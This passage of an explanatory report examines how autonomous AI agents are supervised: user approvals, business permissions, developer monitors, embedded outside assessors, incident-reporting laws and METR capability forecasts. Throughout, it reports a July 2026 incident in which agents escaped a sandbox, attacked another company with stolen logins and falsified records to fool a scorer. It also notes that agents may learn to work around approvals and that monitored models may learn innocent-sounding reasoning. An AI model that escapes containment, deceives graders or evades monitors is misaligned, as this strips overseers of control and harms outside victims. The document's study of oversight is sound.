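Lack of time is only part of the problem. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people in a flight simulator do two tasks themselves while monitoring a computer that did a third. People were much worse at noticing the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They noticed failures well when monitoring the computer was their only task. A user who answers email while an agent behaves properly for hours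 is in conditions close to those in which people did worst.

Repetition also wears people down. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a computer's reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. The number of reminders and how often they repeated mattered, but workload had no clear effect. Ignoring a medical reminder isn't the same as approving an agent's request, but each is the quickest way past the message. Claude Code's users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of plans, which may reflect the same tendency, though most of those requests probably deserved approval.

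More time wouldn't solve every problem with approvals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that many controls check one action at a time, while an agent may work for hours, days or weeks. Each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would have refused. For example, a user might let an agent read a customer list at ten o'clock and upload a file at eleven without connecting the two. OpenAI also warns that an agent can learn what an approval system misses and work around it.

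So approval is most useful for a few decisions that a person can understand on their own, such as a large payment, and is a poor way to supervise hundreds of small technical steps.

### The business that sets permissions

A business usually sees less of an agent's individual choices than the user does, but it controls the accounts, files and networks the agent needs. Limits on this access work without anyone having to react. If an agent's account can't delete backups, the storage system rejects the command immediately. At PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, a limit like this was probably the only control that could have saved the backups.

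The disadvantage is that the business has to predict what could go wrong. If the limits are too tight, the agent keeps stopping and staff will want to loosen them. If they are too loose, the business can cancel the agent's access only after somebody notices the problem. Permissions also work only as well as the software that enforces them, as OpenAI discovered when its agents broke into the service for installing packages.

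Many business agents also run without anyone directing them. Staufer and colleagues describe a common pattern in which employees closely direct an agent while setting it up, at level 1 or 2 on the five-level autonomy scale, and the finished agent then works at levels 3 to 5. A new email or a change in a database can start it. By then, it may have been weeks since anyone considered what the agent should be allowed to do.

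HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets customers build agents, choose their tools and decide whether their actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. HubSpot can't foresee every way customers will use their agents, and customers can't inspect the model inside them, so neither has a full view of the agents. The agents mostly work with a company's internal records, which limits the damage they can do outside the company.

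### What companies disclose about their agents

A business can set permissions more sensibly if it knows what controls an agent already has. The 2025 AI Agent Index tried to document these controls for 30 prominent products.

Staufer and colleagues used AI search tools to find 95 candidates, then applied three sets of criteria. An agent had to:

- make consequential decisions with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things on a computer and adapt to new tasks
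- attract a lot of public interest, or come from a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or took part in certain industry bodies or safety commitments
- be a public product that people without programming skills could use for general purposes

Twelve of the 30 selected agents are chat products, a category that includes Claude Code. Five are browser agents, and 13 are tools for automating business work.

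Seven of the researchers then recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, or 1,350 in total. Each covered particular topics across all the agents, which helped keep judgements consistent, and at least one other person checked every entry. They relied on public information and correspondence with the companies, and did not test how the agents behaved. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% had responded by publication, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

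The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Most of these gaps, 135, were among the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact (eight per agent). In this category, information was missing from 66% of the entries for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight entries, while the agents from Moonshot and Manus each had information for one.

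Only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other companies could cite tests of the underlying model, but an agent's risks also come from its tools, memory and permissions. The researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. According to the AI Agent Index website, companies disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the most advanced autonomy.

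According to the entries on control, 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, even though they could run on their own, and some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to intervene before the agent had finished. Twelve of the 30 agents either offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit.

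Nearly all the agents rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The main exceptions come from Chinese companies that run their own models. A fault in one family could therefore affect many products at once, including those of competing companies. Relying on so few models also makes supervision a little easier, since evaluators can focus on a handful of them, as Staufer and colleagues note.

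A company might have excellent safeguards without disclosing them, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. Still, customers can't rely on a control they don't know about, so nondisclosure makes supervision harder.

The index describes products as they were on 31 December 2025, and some have changed considerably since. It also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, so it would not have included the OpenAI research model that carried out most of the July attack.

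### The developer's automated monitors

A developer can have software, often another AI model, read what its agents do and flag anything suspicious. Such a monitor can read far more than a person can. It can often also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. That would have been very informative in July, when many agents wrote that they were attacking a company outside their task.

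OpenAI already had a system of this kind, in which a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the work of the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of completion, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026). OpenAI said the model consistently did better than employees who reported problems themselves. Such reviews are a good way to learn how agents misbehave, but they start too late to prevent misbehavior during a run, and some of the agents in July ran for days.

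By July, OpenAI was also monitoring the reasoning in many of its main training runs, but not in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on records of the incident and estimated that the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

A day is plenty of time to shut down a test if the people who receive the alert decide to. In June, the on-call team had advised letting the test continue even after staff found the agents' message board. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told top executives that new models weren't being properly monitored during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to proceed quickly so that the models could come out on time. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to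 Govern Them*, argues that blaming the breach on the agents' autonomy obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it. The earlier warnings support that argument. Better detection would have helped, but OpenAI also needed a rule for how to respond when staff detected a problem.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the default was to let the activity continue. OpenAI has also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it wants monitors to be able to stop the activity in the most serious cases without waiting for a person.

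Thirty minutes seems reasonable for an attack that builds up over days, but it is far too long for an agent that can wipe a database in seconds. If 700 agents, about as many as took part in the July attack, each took one action a minute, they would take 21,000 actions before the deadline. Monitoring therefore works best alongside permissions that block the quickest kinds of damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents monitoring as one safeguard among several, including sandboxes and software that blocks actions.

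After the attack, OpenAI also widened the range of work it monitors. It began to require monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in trial-and-error training or evaluations. For models in the more capable Astra class, the rule also covers all other work with tools. METR's October 2026 review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found gaps in what OpenAI's monitoring covered in July.

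Wider coverage produces more false alarms, which may be why the company checks suspicious behaviour in stages. Suppose agents complete a million sessions, ten of them dangerous. A monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags one harmless session in a thousand. Staff would receive about 1,009 alerts, only nine of them real. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take 168 hours to investigate, and staff would soon start treating them as the clinicians treated their reminders. If a second check dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept eight of the nine real ones, staff would receive only about 18 alerts, but they would miss two dangerous sessions instead of one.

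OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers that run before a human responds. The first uses probes, simple detectors that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. A model then reviews the behaviour, an AI agent investigates it, and a second automated investigation follows. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. The audits matter because a monitor that always detects the July attack might still miss a different one.

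Monitors can also fail because of how a developer uses them. If OpenAI trained its models to avoid setting off the monitor, the models might learn to write innocent-sounding reasoning while still doing what the monitor was meant to catch. The company acknowledges this and wants to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide their behaviour. But it can't ignore what the monitor finds, since one purpose of monitoring is to learn which behaviour to correct.

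For long-running agents, OpenAI has tried a monitor that follows the whole session and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. It can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This combines software and human supervision quite well, since the software reads continuously and the person makes a few decisions with more context. But the user still has to understand what went wrong, and may be tempted to press "continue" when the job is nearly finished.

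None of this helps with open-weight models, where any monitoring is up to the person running the agent, who might be the attacker.

### Outside assessors

Outside assessors don't usually watch a company's agents at work, and they can't stop them. They check whether the company's tests and safeguards work as well as it claims. They have weeks or months to do this, but they can examine only what the company shows them.

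Outside testing used to focus on models that were about to come out. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered hacking, deception and work over long periods. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier. OpenAI also never planned to release the model mainly responsible, so pre-release tests might never have included it. Apollo Research adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. An assessor can't learn about these procedures by testing the model alone.

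Some companies had begun to show outsiders more before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic let METR read five passages it had removed from the public version, shared a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

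In September, after details of the July attack had come out, leading AI companies promised to go much further and give assessors "employee-like" access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed this but warned that such assessments might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

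OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors, each with an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and at whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning.

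Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the agreements in more detail. Over six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and many records from earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also had to approve the staff. It is covering the computing and providing equipment and a workspace, but isn't otherwise paying Transluce.

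| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the access | Six METR staff, with less access for other evaluators | Four organisations, each with its own scope |
| How much they can see | Employee-like access | Agreed models, records and tests, which Transluce says is not comparable to employee-like access |
| Who may redact | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
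| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports, but other evaluators have fewer rights | OpenAI can ask for delays, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

METR therefore seems to have better access at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI, but OpenAI has brought in more organisations. The difference in access may be smaller for Anthropic's other evaluators, who don't get METR's terms.

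Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

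Conversations with staff might have been very useful before the July attack. An assessor who spoke to both the team that noticed the forbidden communication in May and the leaders who handled the July outage might have connected the two events, but someone with only the model and its test results probably wouldn't have.

The restriction on publishing could matter even more. If Transluce found serious problems in an internal-only model like the one behind the July attack, it couldn't publish them. Its complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than leaving the findings with the team that built the model, but governments and other companies might not learn of a danger that could affect them.

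Both Transluce and Apollo Research can at least publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce plans to list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and to describe how the refusals affected its conclusions. This disclosure makes a narrow assessment much more useful, because readers can tell a safeguard that passed a thorough test from one that nobody was allowed to examine.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should welcome the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but should be clear that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners has a similar limit. METR's staff may see as much as an examiner would, but they are there because Anthropic invited them, whereas a bank can't make its examiners leave.

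## What laws require for autonomous agents

A few governments have begun to make some of this supervision compulsory, but as of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a law written specifically for agents. The most relevant laws apply to companies that train the largest AI models, and two of the three American state laws haven't taken effect yet.

| Law or policy | In force | Agents or models? | Internal use | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
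|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model rules since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Models, plus high-risk systems whether or not they are agents | Partly, because research and testing before release are exempt | To the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" | For model developers, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Models | Yes | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
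| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Models | Yes | To the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Models | Yes | To the state emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
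| US federal policy | Voluntary | Models | No | None | None |

The state laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Who has to comply

The New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's SB 53. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

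SB 53 regulates the company that trained the model, which leaves out much of what makes an agent dangerous. A business that connects the model to its customer database and lets it delete records has no duties under the law. PocketOS, for example, wouldn't have had to report that its agent deleted the production database.

The definition also leaves out narrow systems, however dangerous they are. A model that could only design viruses wouldn't be a foundation model, so SB 53 wouldn't apply to it. The California legislature acknowledged that foundation models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but it didn't say the same about narrow models. That omission should seem strange to anyone who accepts the argument from skill.

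Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but all three states reserve the penalty for failing to report for large ones.

The state laws cover internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. In California, these summaries go through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the public can't request them.

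The word "any" weakens this duty. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that a reporting duty triggered by risk assessments gives companies a reason to do fewer or less rigorous assessments, unless the law sets minimum requirements.

### Was the July attack reportable?

Bailey's 2026 article for the American Enterprise Institute, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, says the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered reporting under any of the three state laws. The dates alone rule out the New York and Illinois laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that New York delayed enforcement until January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, days before the attack, and according to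 the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of it takes effect in January 2027.

The wording still matters, because all three laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. It can be any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
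- a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in certain circumstances

Nobody was hurt in July, which rules out the categories covering model weights and loss of control.

The catastrophic-risk category nearly covers what OpenAI's agents did. It includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. But the incident must also contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An agent that did $900 million of damage wouldn't meet this test unless it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The damage must come from a single incident, so a thousand separate $2 million accidents wouldn't count either.

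The remaining requirement, that the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", is less clear. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The falsified records that Wijk and colleagues later found make this requirement easier to satisfy, but the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer. The state could argue that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI could reply that it only marked a test.

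The definition also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion probably doesn't apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to make its models falsify records or attack another company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exclusion as covering this kind of test, but that seems too broad.

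Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to meet, because the attack injured nobody, did limited financial damage and fell far short of the scale of disaster the law describes. They add that most improvements in AI somewhat increase the possible consequences of an agent's actions. The opposing argument is that hundreds of agents had just shown they could do two of the things listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI had failed to notice for days. The law doesn't specify how large an increase is material, or what to compare it with.

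California officials have sided with Bailey. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The outside investigators had not yet published their findings on the falsified records, but those findings bear more on deception than on catastrophic risk. Bailey is therefore probably right, though the text of SB 53 is more open to argument than Bailey's flat statement suggests.

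Mandatory reporting would have added little in this case. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. If it discovered the incident on 20 July, when it began to connect its agents to the attack, its report would have been due on 23 July under the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, and on 4 August in California. California's form asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use, and the report would have been confidential. The laws would matter more if a company wanted to keep an attack secret, but such a company could also exploit the unclear definition of a reportable incident.

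### Other ways to enforce the state laws

A developer can break SB 53 without a reportable incident, because it must follow its own safety framework and must not mislead the public about doing so. The first public allegation of a violation was of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had complained about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires little more than adopting a voluntary safety plan and being honest about it. California's Attorney General has since announced an investigation into the July attack, according to Mission Local.

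SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. This might help in a case like July's, since some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs well before the attack. But the new protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to find the agents' message board while repairing a server might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

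Illinois goes further than the other states on outside checks. From 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company and must get access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. These audits will be mandatory, unlike the assessments now under way inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but the company will still choose and pay the auditor. The auditor will mainly check whether the company follows its own framework, so a weak framework could pass.

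### The EU AI Act

Europe's rules for general-purpose models cover more models than the American laws do. The AI Act presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test for systemic risks and reduce them, secure the models and report serious incidents.

The code of practice that accompanies these rules is voluntary, but following it helps developers show that they comply. It gives them two days to first report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The July attack fits the cybersecurity category much better than anything in the state laws, because that category doesn't require proof of deception or $1 billion in damage.

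But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exemption might cover the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack, so OpenAI's duty to report could have depended on the small minority of agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fines can be much larger than in the United States. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Arnold and Llerena also note that the Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries that sign suitable agreements. If the United States signed one, American officials might learn about an incident at an American company from European authorities.

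A separate part of the Act covers high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and operating critical infrastructure. These rules apply to developers and also to businesses that use agents, which must keep the system's logs and assign people to oversee it. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them, to December 2027 for most uses. An agent that fixes bugs on an ordinary website wouldn't normally count as high-risk, even if it had permission to delete everything.

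### US federal policy

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. An executive order from June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government up to 30 days' access to models with strong hacking abilities before releasing them to others. The framework would not have covered the research model in the July attack because OpenAI didn't intend to release it. The order doesn't mention incident reporting.

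Ordinary law still applies to autonomous agents, but it can be hard to apply to what they do. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the July attack, it would probably have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law targets people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Hugging Face could sue for negligence instead, though such a suit is possible only after the damage has happened.

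In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. It doesn't repeal the state laws. All three laws would let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead, but only if such a rule exists.

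### Voluntary frameworks for agents

Governments have paid more attention to agents in their voluntary guidance. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It asks organisations to do four things:

- assess the risks before using an agent, and limit its tools, access and autonomy
- make named people accountable, and require human approval for important or irreversible actions
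- test agents before launch, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards
- tell users what an agent can do, and train them to use it responsibly

The framework covers the permissions and approval steps that the state laws leave out, and it applies even to businesses that merely use agents. But it carries no penalties, so it will probably influence companies that were already fairly careful the most.

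In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Another part of NIST has asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. In this work so far, NIST has mostly asked companies for information and cooperation. Reliable identities would help a business trace an action to a particular agent, but they would help less against agents that use stolen login details, as those in July did.

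### The dispute over new rules

Bailey thinks too many policymakers are still legislating for chatbots, and the July attack supports that complaint. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reports are meant to help the government find out what happened, but SB 53 can require a company to know whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it has to report anything. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and failed safeguards, even if nobody has been harmed. They also want governments to have the power to investigate and to see more of the models that companies use internally.

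State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An audit might have revealed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its tests. A shutdown switch would have helped less, because OpenAI could already stop the agents, and in June its on-call staff had advised against doing so.

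Legislators have also narrowed the rules that did pass. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. New York's original wording was broader and covered models that acted without a user's request, provided there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A spokesperson for its author told the San Francisco Public Press that it could include events that hadn't yet caused harm. Under that wording, whether the July attack was reportable would still have depended on evidence of increased risk, but nobody would have needed to show deception. The version that the New York State Senate (2026) published in January replaced this wording with California's.

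Lawmakers had reasons to be cautious about broad rules. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A rule covering everything an agent does without being asked could apply to minor errors, such as a shopping agent buying the wrong printer paper. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Reviewing 20,000 reports a year, at an hour each, would take the state about ten full-time staff.

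Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing SB 1047. He said a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security. This is a good objection if narrow or cheap systems can be dangerous. It applies almost equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

Arnold and Llerena's proposals would reduce the burden on companies. Minor incidents could go into periodic, anonymised summaries, and regulators could drop a category of incident once they understood it well. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That weakens the claim that tougher rules would be unworkable, although a company of OpenAI's size can afford paperwork that might hold back a smaller competitor. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener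 and legislators from New York and Illinois have asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves.

Legislators could avoid some of the difficulty by requiring reports of events that are easier to verify, such as a developer's model gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's computers. Investigators could usually check this from logs, without deciding whether the model was deceptive or what it might do next. The rule would have covered the July attack and would not apply to the shopping agent. It would miss early signs inside a company's own network, such as the message board in May, so it would work best alongside summaries of less serious incidents.

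SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027 whether to update some of the law's definitions, including "frontier model" and "frontier developer" but not "critical safety incident". In New York, the office that enforces the RAISE Act will be able to consider additional reporting requirements through regulation, so the state may not need a new law to expand what companies must disclose.

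## Whether capability can be measured and forecast in time

Governments receive incident reports only after something has gone wrong. To act sooner, officials and companies need to know what today's agents can do and what the next ones will be able to do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known attempt to measure and forecast these abilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.

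### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, with tools, in six separate runs per task.
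3. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR normally counts these as failures.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as the logarithm of task length rises.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp[*b*(ln *t* − ln *h*)]),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the part in square brackets is zero and *p* is one half.

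The people METR hires to time its tasks have about five years' experience on average but are new to the project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new freelancer could do in two hours. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can run unattended for five hours or do half of what an employee does in that time.

A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its abilities were uneven even within this fairly narrow range of technical work.

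### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for the task length gives

*t*₈₀ = *h* × exp(−1.39/*b*).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which collects figures from METR's data file, lists Claude Opus 4.5 with a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. Those figures imply a *b* of about 0.77. At that value, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so tasks must be about a sixth as long for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. If *b* were 3, with the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about three hours.

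Models can rank differently on the 50% and 80% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6.4 hours, but its 80% horizon is shorter, at 70 minutes compared with Gemini's 90. A criminal who can try again after a failure might get more out of Claude, while a company that wants to leave an agent alone might do better with Gemini. These estimates are uncertain enough that the order could change.

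Even an 80% success rate is far too low for an agent with access to a live database. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, which would be the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 99% of the time. Estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% would put the horizon at under a minute, but METR didn't design the test to measure such high reliability.

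### A worked forecast

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, or roughly every seven months. Since 2023, it had doubled every 131 days, and since 2024 every 89 days. A forecast therefore depends heavily on which period one extends:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time in months).

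Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Over the next three months, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 6.7 hours if it doubled every seven months (5 × 2^(3/7)), or about 8.4 hours if it doubled every four months (5 × 2^(3/4)).

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was 14.5 hours. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and its current estimate is about 12 hours. Both forecasts were lower, but they fall within the 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so this result alone couldn't show that progress had sped up.

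Later models give the forecast a longer test:

| Model | Months after November 2025 | Forecast, seven-month doubling | Forecast, four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.7 hours | 8.4 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 5 | 8.2 hours | 11.9 hours | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 13.5 hours | 28.3 hours | About a working week, with new tasks |

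The estimate for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the results show that the length of tasks AI can complete is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled three times in ten months. That fits the faster trend much better, although METR changed the tasks during that period. The table also includes only models that did unusually well. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a horizon of about 5.7 hours, below even the slower forecast. Record holders are useful for tracking the most dangerous model, but they are a poor guide to what a typical leading model can do.

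The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum user's reanalysis of the data, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR also ignores people who failed a task, and including them raised the horizons by 28–47%.

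An error of that size, a factor of 2.3, is about 1.2 doublings. With a four-month doubling time, it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. That shift would make little difference to a government that needs two years to pass a law, because the law would be late either way.

But doublings of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range could make later progress look more predictable than it is.

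### How forecasters did

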